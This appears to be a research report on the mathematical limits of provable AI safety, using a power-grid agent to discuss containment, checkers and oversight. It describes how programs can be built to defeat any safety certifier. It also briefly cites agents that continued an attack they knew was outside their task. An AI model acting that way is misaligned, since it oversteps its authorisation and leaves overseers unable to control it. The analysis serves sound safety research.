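# The limits of provable safety for advanced AI

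## What a guarantee of safety would have to say

Research on provable safety aims to prove mathematically, as well as test, that an AI system will not do certain harmful things. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers have long used proofs to rule out particular errors in operating systems and aircraft controllers. Some researchers want to extend it to AI systems that plan and act on their own. Others argue that this would run into limits of mathematics and of knowledge that better engineering will not remove. The strongest form of their argument is that no single proof can establish that an advanced AI system will never cause a catastrophe in any environment.

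In this debate, a guarantee is a justified statement that a given system keeps a given property under stated conditions for a stated period. A catastrophe is harm so large and irreversible that even one occurrence is unacceptable.

Suppose a country lets an AI agent, a system that makes plans and carries them out with little or no human oversight, run its power grid. The agent reads measurements from power stations, lines and substations, sets how much each station generates, and opens and closes the breakers that connect parts of the network. Before switching it on, the government wants proof that the agent will never cause a cascading blackout, in which one line fails, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, and those overload and disconnect in turn until much of the country is dark.

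### How formal verification works

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to show that a system meets an exact requirement. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes this as M ⊨ P, meaning that a model M satisfies a property P. M may be a program or an abstract description of a larger machine. If M interacts with its surroundings, engineers add a description of the environment, E, and prove that M satisfies P when it runs in E. For a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system; for a controller, it is a model of whatever the controller controls. Writing E down also makes the proof's assumptions explicit.

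A verification tool therefore takes a system, an environment and a property, and outputs yes or no. According to *Sciduction* (2012), some tools also supply a proof when the answer is yes. One well-known success is seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a formal description of what it should do. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that correctness for ordinary software like this is relative to a fixed, known model of the machine. AI systems, however, often act in surroundings that their designers know only in part.

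*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the names that most of the later debate uses for the parts of a guarantee. The specification is an exact, formal statement of what counts as safe behaviour. For the grid agent, it would define which states of the network amount to a cascading blackout. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the grid agent, it would cover the physics of power flow and include some account of weather, demand, equipment faults and people. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether the agent meets the specification, given the world model. The certificate is finite evidence, such as a proof, that a verifier can check mechanically.

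A proof can be very hard to find but is comparatively easy to check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code. The government's inspectors would need to trust the checker, the specification and the world model, but they would not need to understand the agent or trust whoever found the proof.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that drew on more than 100 conference participants, describes formal verification as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". It adds that the methods of 2025 could not provide strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. It also separates verification (did I build the system right?) from validation (did I build the right system?). Even a flawless proof offers no protection against a kind of blackout that the grid's specification leaves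 out.

### Sound, complete, decidable, confirmable

A verifier is sound if it never approves an unsafe system, and complete if it approves every safe one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a verifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by approving everything. It is harder to build a verifier that is both sound and complete and gives a regulator an answer within a reasonable time.

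A question is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. "Does the agent's program open breaker 12 within its first thousand steps on this input?" is decidable, because an inspector can run the program for a thousand steps and check whether it does.

Without the time limit, the question is whether the program ever opens breaker 12. If it does, an inspector who keeps watching will eventually see it happen, and the step number serves as a certificate that anyone can check by running the program that far. If it never does, the inspector may wait forever. Such a property is confirmable, meaning that some algorithm eventually confirms every true case but may run forever on the others. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares such a procedure to a smoke alarm, which is conclusive only when it rings.

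A safety claim such as "the program never opens breaker 12" covers every future step, so no period of running without incident can establish it. A short proof can establish it for some programs, such as those whose code has no way to send a command to that breaker. For others, a proof may be out of reach. Pérez-Acle describes a program that works through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is short and easy to read, and it is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so the program would pass every feasible test run, but proving it safe would mean proving the conjecture, which was still open in November 2026.

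### The universal guarantee

A universal guarantee is one guarantee meant to cover every environment and all future time, with no further conditions. For the grid agent, S, it reads:

*For every environment e and every time t, system S causes no catastrophe.*

In symbols, this is ∀e ∀t ¬C(S, e, t), where C(S, e, t) means that S, running in environment e, causes a catastrophe at time t. A single pair of e and t at which S causes a catastrophe such as a blackout refutes the statement, but no finite list of safe pairs proves it.

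"Every environment" includes bad weather, but also forged sensor readings, a sabotaged substation, neighbouring grids controlled by other AI agents, and equipment that nobody has invented yet. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the safety they would provide. The top rank uses no world model and instead requires the specification to hold in every possible world. They think that level of rigour may suit a system's sensors but will not be available for social phenomena, which a national grid involves because it has customers, traders and enemies. Some environments would also defeat any controller. If saboteurs cut enough lines at once, the power will fail whatever the agent does. The statement can be true only if C excludes such cases, which depends on how "causes" is defined.

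A guarantee that holds "every time" has no time limit. Dalrymple and colleagues show how much this matters with a simple calculation. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A proof that the agent stays safe for n steps in the model then supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> that it stays safe in the real world. For any fixed ε above zero, this bound approaches zero as n grows. If ε is one in a million and there is one step per second, the bound is about 92 per cent after a day and practically zero after a year. The grid might still run for decades without trouble, but the proof would no longer be a reason to expect it.

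The guarantee also has to account for changes to S, since developers will update the agent. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) treats the safety of a fixed system as a separate problem from whether safety persists when the system modifies itself. A guarantee for all time has to cover whatever the agent becomes or require that it never change.

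A conditional guarantee is more modest, because it holds only if listed assumptions about the system and its surroundings are true. One for the grid might be that the agent will cause no cascading blackout in the next year, provided that demand stays below a stated limit, the sensor readings are genuine and no more than two lines fail at once. The guarantee could also set an upper bound on the probability of a blackout instead of ruling one out.

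### Three claims behind the word "impossible"

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that people use "impossible" both for a mathematical proof from axioms and for "I can't see any way to do that". In arguments about provable safety, the word covers at least three claims that technical results might support, and each has different implications.

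- No general procedure sorts all systems into safe and unsafe. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved the theorem behind this claim, which concerns all computer programs at once.
- No proof exists for one particular system, such as the grid agent.
- The available evidence does not settle whether the system is safe.

The absence of a general procedure does not rule out verifying a particular system. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) stress in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that the keyword in the theorem is "arbitrary". No algorithm can judge every AI system, but developers can build particular systems from parts and operations that already have proofs. Even Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone can control advanced AI, accepts that a program that plays noughts and crosses can be fully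 verified from its source code.

To show that no proof of the grid agent's safety exists, a critic would need an argument about that agent specifically. Gödel's incompleteness theorem supplies only part of this argument. It shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, with rules that a machine can list, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Gumbau Mezquita infers that some systems are safe although a given formal system cannot prove it. This inference does not identify those systems, and a proof missing from one formal system may exist in a stronger one.

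Even where a proof of safety exists, an inspector who sees only the agent's responses to test cases may be unable to tell a safe agent from one that fails under a rare condition absent from the tests. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives such limits for tests that observe only behaviour. Access to the agent's code or internal workings might remove this difficulty. In Pérez-Acle's theorems, by contrast, the inspector may read the code and take unlimited time, and the only obstacle is computation.

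None of the three claims implies that a system is dangerous. Gumbau Mezquita notes that a self-modifying system may be safe even though no algorithm can, in general, certify its future safety. The claims need different evidence, so this report discusses them separately from here on.

### Why catastrophe raises the standard of evidence

Most AI research reports how well a system does on average, but a claim about catastrophe concerns the worst case. The reasoning in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) implies that a benchmark score of 99.9 per cent is less informative than the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed, because a safety claim has to rule those cases out. Suppose the grid agent makes one decision per second and gets one in a million wrong. It then makes about 31 errors a year. Most of them may be harmless, but the average does not show that all of them are.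 *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) adds that a single failure can spread when a system copies itself.

Other technologies became reliable partly through failure. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Societies could absorb those collapses and go on building, but they could not do the same after a catastrophe in the sense used here.

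Advanced AI also lacks the historical data from which an insurer or a safety engineer would normally start. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) names this as one source of deep uncertainty. Another is that training fits billions of internal values to data, so developers have no complete blueprint of how the result works. Smaller incidents help investigators understand how agents go wrong, but they supply no failure rate for national blackouts. Großmann, for example, cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 hacking episode in which agents noted that an attack was outside their task and continued anyway.

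Researchers disagree about how much certainty is enough. Yampolskiy argued in 2022 that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where humanity's existence is at risk. Touzet and colleagues, however, found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine deterministic guarantees for unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks. A universal guarantee, taken literally, would exceed what any of these industries provides. Supporters of proof have also been cautious. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) quotes Luke Muehlhauser's warning that nobody can be fully certain that formal reasoning is free of errors, so "provable safety" should never be taken to mean a 100 per cent guarantee.

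### Why "catastrophe" is hard to specify

A verifier works on formulas, so someone has to define "catastrophe" as a formula. A first attempt for the grid might be that no more than five million customers ever lose power for more than an hour. The agent could satisfy this rule by disconnecting four million customers, hospitals included, at every sign of trouble. A much lower threshold would forbid the deliberate disconnections that can stop a cascade from spreading. Dalrymple and colleagues relate the general problem to Goodhart's law. A measurable proxy may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises against the proxy, so a more capable planner needs a more exact specification.

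The specification also has to define causation, including whether an agent causes a blackout if a storm brings down a line and the agent fails to reroute power in time. Counting omissions would make the agent responsible for everything it could have prevented, but excluding them would let an agent meet the specification by sitting idle while the grid collapses. Researchers have proposed formal, theoretical definitions of harm and causation, but "harm" is a vague word, and a formula has to classify each disputed case as harm or not.

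Whether a system counts as safe can also depend on when it is judged. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. This would have looked harmless by the standards of the time, but a judge who went only by eventual consequences might condemn it decades later. Großmann concludes that the standard has to be fixed in advance, but also argues that nobody can foresee all catastrophic risks, since small changes in a complex society can interact and cross thresholds. A specification can rule out only the kinds of harm its wording covers, so it can't support a promise of "no catastrophe", which includes kinds of harm nobody has thought of.

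Still, engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, and Dalrymple and colleagues observe that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, one can formally state what makes a self-driving car safe without formally defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. A cascading blackout is relatively easy to specify, because engineers can describe much of it in physical quantities. The hardest specification on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale would encode everything humans might want in every context. Even a good proof about blackouts would cover only that catastrophe, and a general-purpose agent might cause others.

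### From Rice's theorem to the papers of 2026

The argument is based mathematically on a theorem that Rice published in 1953. Yampolskiy introduced "unverifiability" as a named limit on proofs, software and intelligent agents in a September 2016 preprint, which *Physica Scripta* published in July 2017. A survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, followed in 2021.

Formal papers then came in quick succession. Melo and colleagues published theirs in May 2025, and *The Alignment Trap* appeared in June. In 2026, Srivastava's paper appeared in February, Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* in March, Gumbau Mezquita's paper in June, and Pérez-Acle's and Großmann's papers in November.

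## Why no general test separates safe from unsafe programs

No single test can determine, for every program, whether its code will ever cause a blackout. The proof builds on a result from the 1930s, when Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no algorithm solves the halting problem.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program M and input w, whether M eventually stops when run on w. Many cases are easy, but no procedure answers every case correctly.

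Suppose a procedure D could always predict correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. Give every program a number, so that D(n, n) is the prediction for program n running on its own number. A programmer could then write a program G that takes a number n, runs D(n, n), loops forever if D predicts that program n halts, and halts if D predicts that it runs forever. G has a number too. When G runs on its own number, it halts if D predicts that it won't and loops forever if D predicts that it will halt. Either way, D is wrong about G, so no such D exists.

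An observer can still confirm that M halts by running it until it stops, but no general procedure can confirm that M never halts. If one existed, a computer could alternate between the two procedures, one step each, until one of them finished, and that would solve the halting problem. Pérez-Acle derives a family of limits on safety checking from this fact.

### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) applied the result to AI safety. It describes a program that first runs M on w where M cannot affect the outside world. If M halts, the program then runs a harmful routine that takes finite time. On the power grid, this routine could open enough breakers to start a cascade.

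Now suppose that a perfect safety test existed, one that always answered correctly whether a program would do harm. Anyone could use it to solve the halting problem:

1. Choose any program M and input w.
2. Write the program "run M on w in isolation, then open the breakers". This is a mechanical task, and the writer does not need to know whether M halts.
3. Apply the safety test to the new program without running it.
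4. If the test predicts harm, M halts on w. If it predicts no harm, M runs forever.

No algorithm solves the halting problem, so a perfect safety test cannot exist. The argument holds even if harm is defined as a single forbidden action. More computing power would not help. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that even a superintelligent machine would face the same limit, because it would be a physical device and ordinary computers can simulate any known physical process, though sometimes very slowly.

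Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containing a superintelligence is "incomputable". Under their definition of containment, a control strategy must stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and must allow it to act otherwise. A controller that blocked everything would prevent all harm but fail this definition, because it would also block harmless actions. The result therefore rules out a controller that is both sound and complete for all programs, but not one that is only sound.

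### Rice's theorem and its scope

Rice's theorem extends the argument from harm to almost any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof uses the same trick. Suppose a program that runs forever without output has the property, and let Q be a program that lacks it. We can write a third program that silently runs M on w and, if M halts, then behaves exactly like Q. This program has the property if M runs forever and lacks it if M halts, so a test for the property would solve the halting problem. If the program that runs forever without output lacks the property, the same argument works with a Q that has it.

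The theorem applies only to properties of a program's behaviour, not to properties of its text. Anyone can check whether a program is under a thousand lines long, or contains the command that opens breaker 12, by reading the code. Alfonseca and colleagues omit this condition when they state the theorem, and say that every property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita includes the condition and argues that safety meets it, because safety depends on what a system does.

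Fox disputes that last step, because some safety requirements also concern how a program works. A program might write a secret into memory and erase it before producing any output. Its outputs would be harmless, but anyone with access to the memory could have read the secret. A driving program that always reaches the right decision too late is not safe either. Fox proves that no property that limits running time is purely behavioural, because a programmer can always slow a program down without changing its outputs. Rice's theorem alone therefore does not show that such properties are undecidable.

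The objection is correct, but it does not make these properties decidable. Fox also gives an example of a property that depends partly on the code and is still undecidable. The halting construction may apply directly where Rice's theorem does not. Suppose a computer can simulate M without writing any secret into memory. Then a program that simulates M and afterwards publishes a secret meets even Fox's stricter definition of containment if and only if M never halts. A deadline changes the question, because an inspector can run the program until the deadline passes, although that may take impractically long.

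### What checkable evidence can confirm

When a question is undecidable, inspectors may be able to confirm only one of its two answers, or neither. Pérez-Acle separates these cases in a setting where an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and every entry needs a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 1 establishes what such rulebooks can cover for three kinds of requirement.

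| Requirement | Example on the grid | Are all violations confirmable? | Is all compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Never open breaker 12 | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | Publish the same log whatever the value of a secret | No | No |
| Duty to respond | Eventually answer every request from an operator | No | No |

If a program is forbidden to open breaker 12, the step at which it opens the breaker proves a violation. No method can supply a checkable proof of compliance for every program that complies, because the program "run M on w, then open breaker 12" complies exactly when M never halts on w, and no method can prove this in every case where it is true.

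Confidentiality is harder because no general test can confirm every case of compliance or every leak. Suppose the secret is a single bit that records whether a power station is out of service. The public log must contain the same entries whether the bit is 0 or 1, though their timing may differ. One program runs M on w and publishes the bit only if M halts, so it keeps the secret exactly when M runs forever. Confirming compliance would therefore require confirming that M never halts, which no general test can do for every M and w. Another program publishes a 0 immediately if the bit is 0, but if the bit is 1 it publishes a 0 only after M halts. If M runs forever, the log has an entry only when the bit is 0, which reveals the bit. To confirm this leak, an inspector would again have to confirm that M never halts, and waiting cannot establish this because the missing entry may only be late.

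There is also no general procedure for confirming that a program meets the duty to respond, or that it violates it. One program could receive request number n, run M for n steps, and answer unless M has halted by then. It answers every request exactly when M never halts, which no general procedure can confirm. A program that answers only after M halts violates the duty exactly when M never halts, so violations can't be confirmed in general either.

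Pérez-Acle's Theorem 2 gives the common reason. A record is a finite list of a program's visible actions on finitely many inputs. A set of programs defined by visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when an algorithm can list records such that a program belongs to the set if and only if its behaviour matches or continues one of them. "Opens breaker 12" meets this condition because once a record includes that action, nothing the program does later can undo it. "Never opens breaker 12" fails because the program's next action could break the rule, and "Answers every request" fails because a record covers only finitely many requests.

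Every rule about visible behaviour either permits or forbids a silent program, one that never visibly does anything. If the rule permits some programs and forbids others, whichever group contains the silent program is not confirmable, because a program that has been idle so far may still act. People who write rules can use the theorem to choose requirements that can be confirmed. A requirement that the agent send a test signal to the control room at start-up is confirmable, but a requirement that it never overload a line is not.

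### The Goldbach program

The Goldbach program opens breaker 12 only if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the breaker will never open, but no amount of observation can confirm this, because the breaker would also stay closed until the program found a counterexample.

Pérez-Acle ran this program in tests of up to a million steps, checking every even number up to 2,000,004, and it passed them all. A similar program, built around the false conjecture that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001. The test can catch only violations that occur before it ends.

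However, a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would be a finite document, and it would certify the program for all time. Pérez-Acle's summary, that finite evidence can establish only what a finite record settles, is therefore too strong for individual programs, since a particular program may have a proof that establishes far more than any record of its behaviour. The summary is accurate for the set of all safe programs, because no method of certification covers every one of them.

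A close relative of the Goldbach program became provably safe in 2026. It opens breaker 12 only when it finds a counterexample to a weaker conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two positive whole numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. In September, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved this conjecture, and the proof passed a check in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

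The same happened with the Riemann hypothesis, a more famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis can be restated as a claim that every whole number passes a certain computable check, so a program could run the check on each number in turn and open the breaker at the first failure. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) dates the announcement of a proof to 20 November 2026. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and wrote it in Lean. The proof settled whether that program is safe, but the halting problem remains unsolvable.

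Even a checked proof covers only the exact statement given to the checker. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, replacing an equation with a subtraction that gives zero instead of a negative number. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. All six checks that Karazoupis ran correctly accepted the proof, because it was valid for the statement as written, but it would not have shown that the Goldbach program is safe.

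### What Gödel's theorem adds

The limit on algorithms implies a limit on proofs, which is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In a formal system F, such as the usual axioms of set theory, a machine can check every proof. A program is safe if it has not opened breaker 12 by any step t. If F could prove every true safety claim of this kind and no false ones, a computer could list all the proofs in F and eventually confirm every safe program. Theorem 1 rules this out, so if F proves no false safety claims, some safe programs have no proof of safety in F.

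One can write such a program explicitly. Let Q be a program that searches the proofs in F for one showing that Q itself never opens the breaker, and opens the breaker if it finds one. (A standard result in computability theory allows a program to use its own code in this way.) If F contained such a proof, Q would find it and open the breaker, so F would have proved something false. Therefore, if F proves nothing false, it contains no such proof. Q then searches forever without opening the breaker, so it is safe, but F cannot prove that it is safe.

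Pérez-Acle uses the same device to show that every sound rulebook of n bits fails to approve some safe program of about n bits. In a demonstration with four simple certifiers, none approved the program built to evade it. Each program was about 940 characters longer than its certifier, and none performed the forbidden action in 100,000 steps.

The argument above does prove that Q is safe, but it needs the assumption that F is consistent, which F itself cannot prove. Adding this assumption as an axiom creates a stronger system that can prove Q safe, but there is another safe program whose safety the stronger system cannot prove. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turing studied what happens when one repeats this step. If each extension is chosen well, every true statement that a checkable property holds for all natural numbers becomes provable at some stage,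 including any true claim that a program never opens the breaker. However, no machine can always tell which ways of continuing the sequence of extensions are valid.

Gumbau Mezquita infers that a verifier working in a fixed formal system must either miss some safe systems or be inconsistent and issue false certificates. That is right for a verifier meant to cover every system. But a verifier that misses some safe systems can still be sound, and it may be able to certify the grid agent, since Gödel's theorem does not imply that the grid agent resembles Q.

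### From all programs to one program

The theorems show that every proposed verifier gives a wrong answer or no answer on some program, but that program can differ from one verifier to the next. No single program makes every verifier fail, because either the trivial procedure that always outputs "safe" or the one that always outputs "unsafe" is correct about it. The difficulty with a single program is finding a good reason to trust one of these answers, and undecidability does not rule out such a reason.

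Some reasons are easy to find. Consider this program for the grid:

```
repeat forever:
    read the current demand
    calculate a forecast
    show the forecast on the screen
```

Suppose a program in this language can open a breaker only with the instruction OPEN and cannot change its own code. This program never opens a breaker, because every step carries out one of the instructions listed and none of them is OPEN. This one-sentence proof covers every possible demand reading and an unlimited number of steps. It would hold even if nobody could tell whether the forecast calculation ever finishes, since a calculation that never finishes does not open a breaker either. The proof does not establish whether the forecast is accurate or what people will do after reading it.

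Such cases are common among small programs. Pérez-Acle tried sound methods, including this kind of inspection, on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small test language. The methods settled the safety question for 98.2 per cent of the programs and were never wrong. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical", because it appears reliably in programs written to defeat a checker and rarely in random ones. However, we can't infer from tiny or random programs how often a proof would be available for a trained AI agent.

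Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers already verify programs, but argue that this works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They say a superintelligent machine would use a programming language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. But the forecasting program could be written in such a language and accept any input, and its proof would still hold. Some agents that can simulate any other program can also be classified as safe or unsafe. An agent that carried out every command in whatever code it received would be easy to classify as unsafe, because someone could send it code that opens the breakers. Another agent could be just as good at simulation but provably harmless to the grid if it ran the code in isolation, with no way to pass on a command.

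Only a practical concern remains of their answer. A useful grid agent must be able to operate breakers, so nobody can certify it by noting that it lacks the instruction to operate them. A proof would have to show that it uses the breakers safely, and the code produced by training may offer no convenient way to prove that. This is a serious obstacle, but it does not follow from the halting problem.

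### Wider claims about AI

Several papers draw conclusions about advanced AI that are broader than these theorems support. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a property of an agent's performance across a range of tasks, and argues that no computable procedure can soundly and completely certify it. This conclusion would be reasonable for a procedure meant to judge every possible agent. But Majumdar also calls self-improvement schemes "ill-posed" if they rely on an agent certifying its own general intelligence, and such an agent might need a proof only about itself. Majumdar's definition also includes limits on time and computing power. Fox's result implies that a property with a time limit is not purely behavioural, so Rice's theorem does not cover it without further argument.

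Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* combines the halting problem with Gödel's theorem and other results to argue that complete control of a superintelligence is impossible. Haider defines complete control as predicting all of an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every scenario. Predicting actions and ensuring safety are different tasks, and the forecasting program meets its safety requirement even if nobody can predict its forecasts. Haider also compares Gödel's unprovable statements to the order "Disobey this order", which no AI could consistently obey. Operators can avoid giving contradictory orders, and such orders have no bearing on whether an agent can follow an ordinary rule about breakers.

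Work outside AI has also mistaken a limit on classifying all programs for a limit on proving something about one program. In *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model*, Buono (2026) accepts that a proof can certify a particular sorting program. But Buono argues that Rice's theorem blocks any certificate that a particular program quickly solves SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true, because such a certificate would imply that a huge family of other problems also has fast solutions. That implication is correct, but Rice's theorem rules out only an algorithm that classifies all programs, not a proof about one program, even if that proof has far-reaching consequences.

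Gumbau Mezquita writes that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of "a Turing-complete AGI" is undecidable, which reads like a claim about a single system. Elsewhere, Gumbau Mezquita concedes that one fixed system can be verified at one moment, and bases the broader conclusion on what happens when systems modify themselves. Li and colleagues make a more careful claim about a class of systems that includes, for every program, one that simulates it and switches goals if it halts. They show that no algorithm can decide for every system in the class whether it will keep its goal forever. They conclude that oversight has to take place during operation because complete certification in advance is impossible. But the theorem gives no reason to monitor a system already proved to keep its goal, though there may be other good reasons to do so.

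The general result applies most directly when an AI agent keeps producing new programs. Suppose the grid agent writes a new control script every hour and a gatekeeper has to judge each one. Pérez-Acle gives three conditions for the theorems to apply. The scripts must be in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time. The rule must concern visible behaviour, and every verdict must come with evidence that a machine can check. Under these conditions, no gatekeeper can approve every safe script and reject every unsafe one. A gatekeeper can still require a proof with each script and reject any script without one. This would exclude infinitely many safe scripts, but none that the grid needs, as long as the agent can find a provable way to write those.

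## How the size and complexity of a system limit its checker

The halting problem concerns programs with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2<sup>m</sup> possible states. If it runs a fixed program without outside input, each state determines the next, so within 2<sup>m</sup> steps it either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats from then on. Whether breaker 12 will ever open is therefore decidable for such a machine, because an inspector who watches for 2<sup>m</sup> steps without seeing it open knows that it never will.

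Checking a toy controller with 20 bits of memory in this way would take about a million steps. Checking one with 80 bits, enough to store ten letters of text, would take 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

### Programs that always halt

Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of simple operations on each input. Suppose the input has L bits and a computable "judge" function labels every pair of input and output as acceptable or not. An inspector could then decide whether the network ever produces an unacceptable output by running it on all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs and applying the judge to each result, but Melo and colleagues accept that this is intractable. They prefer to run the judge while the system is in use and replace every rejected output with a default that the judge accepts.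 This method needs a correct judge and an acceptable default for every situation. A system controlling a power grid during a storm may have no such default, since doing nothing could let a cascade of failures spread.

Agents complicate this because they run a network in a loop. Each pass through the network ends, but the loop may not. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest giving the system the goal U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where the penalty C(t) for running for time t eventually exceeds the reward R(s) for reaching any state s. The counter is more reliable because it stops the agent whatever its goal, while the penalty stops only an agent that maximises U, and training may not produce one.

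Knowing that a program always halts is not enough to make its safety decidable. Melo and colleagues write as if it were, but their argument also needs the limit on input length. Pérez-Acle shows why with a program that receives a number n, runs some machine M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, and it outputs 0 on every input exactly when M never halts. No algorithm can decide, for every program that always halts, whether it ever outputs 1, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. If n has at most L bits, an inspector can decide this by trying every value.

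Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a finite problem can still be too large to check, and suggest limiting systems to something like 2<sup>80</sup> possible states instead of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. Even then, a million inspectors working in parallel, each checking a billion states per second, would need about 38 years. Melo and colleagues also stress that halting makes it possible to determine whether a system is safe, but does not make it safe.

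### Every finite machine at once

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem concerns finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them, such as substations and the lines that connect them. A first-order sentence describes such a structure with phrases like "for every object" and "there is an object", as in "Every substation has a line to another substation". Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure.

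The proof uses the halting problem again. For any machine M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M, from its starting position until it halts. The objects stand for moments in time and positions in memory, and the relations record what M does at each moment. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when M halts. Its negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts, so an algorithm that listed all sentences true in every finite structure would confirm every case of non-halting.

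Gumbau Mezquita treats finite structures as possible hardware configurations and concludes from Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. The theorem covers finite structures with no upper limit on their size. If the structures can have at most N objects, only finitely many need checking, because copies that differ only in the names of their objects count as one. A government that buys a grid agent knows how much memory its computers have, so the theorem does not prevent it from certifying that installation. The theorem would matter if the supplier promised that the same design was safe on computers of any size.

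A size limit does not make the check practical. With ten objects and one relation that may or may not hold from each object to each object, there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible arrangements, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even a single structure can take a lot of computation, because the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's size. He infers that some specifications have no sub-exponential checking procedure if P ≠ PSPACE, but that assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures. PSPACE-hardness also describes how the required computation grows across a family of problems, so it does not establish how much is needed to check one particular agent.

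### What a time limit costs

Operators can also limit a program to T steps, which lets an inspector check it by running it to the end. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 3, the budget theorem, shows that no checker can always answer sooner by reading the code and always be right.

Let D be a checker that is always right about what programs do within T steps. One can write a program, d<sub>T</sub>, that does the following:

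1. Run D on the code of d<sub>T</sub> itself, with the time limit T.
2. If D answers "safe", open breaker 12.
3. If D answers "unsafe", stop without doing anything.

If D answered early enough for d<sub>T</sub> to act within the time limit, its answer would be wrong. D is always right, so it must still be running when the time is nearly up. Running D inside d<sub>T</sub> adds overhead. If this overhead multiplies the running time by at most a constant factor, D needs at least about T/c steps for some constant c. The program d<sub>T</sub> can be very short, because only the number T grows with the time limit. A limit of a trillion steps adds only about 40 bits.

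Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full time was always right. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction. So in the worst case, a check that is always right cannot be much faster than running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. A faster checker must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

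Pérez-Acle applies the theorem to machines with m bits of memory by setting T to 2<sup>m</sup>. An always-correct checker then needs on the order of 2<sup>m</sup> steps for some program whose code is about m bits long. But this program has to run the whole checker inside itself, and the proof does not show that it can do so in m bits of memory. The proof therefore does not establish that checking machines with m bits of memory takes 2<sup>m</sup> steps, although watching them run can take that long.

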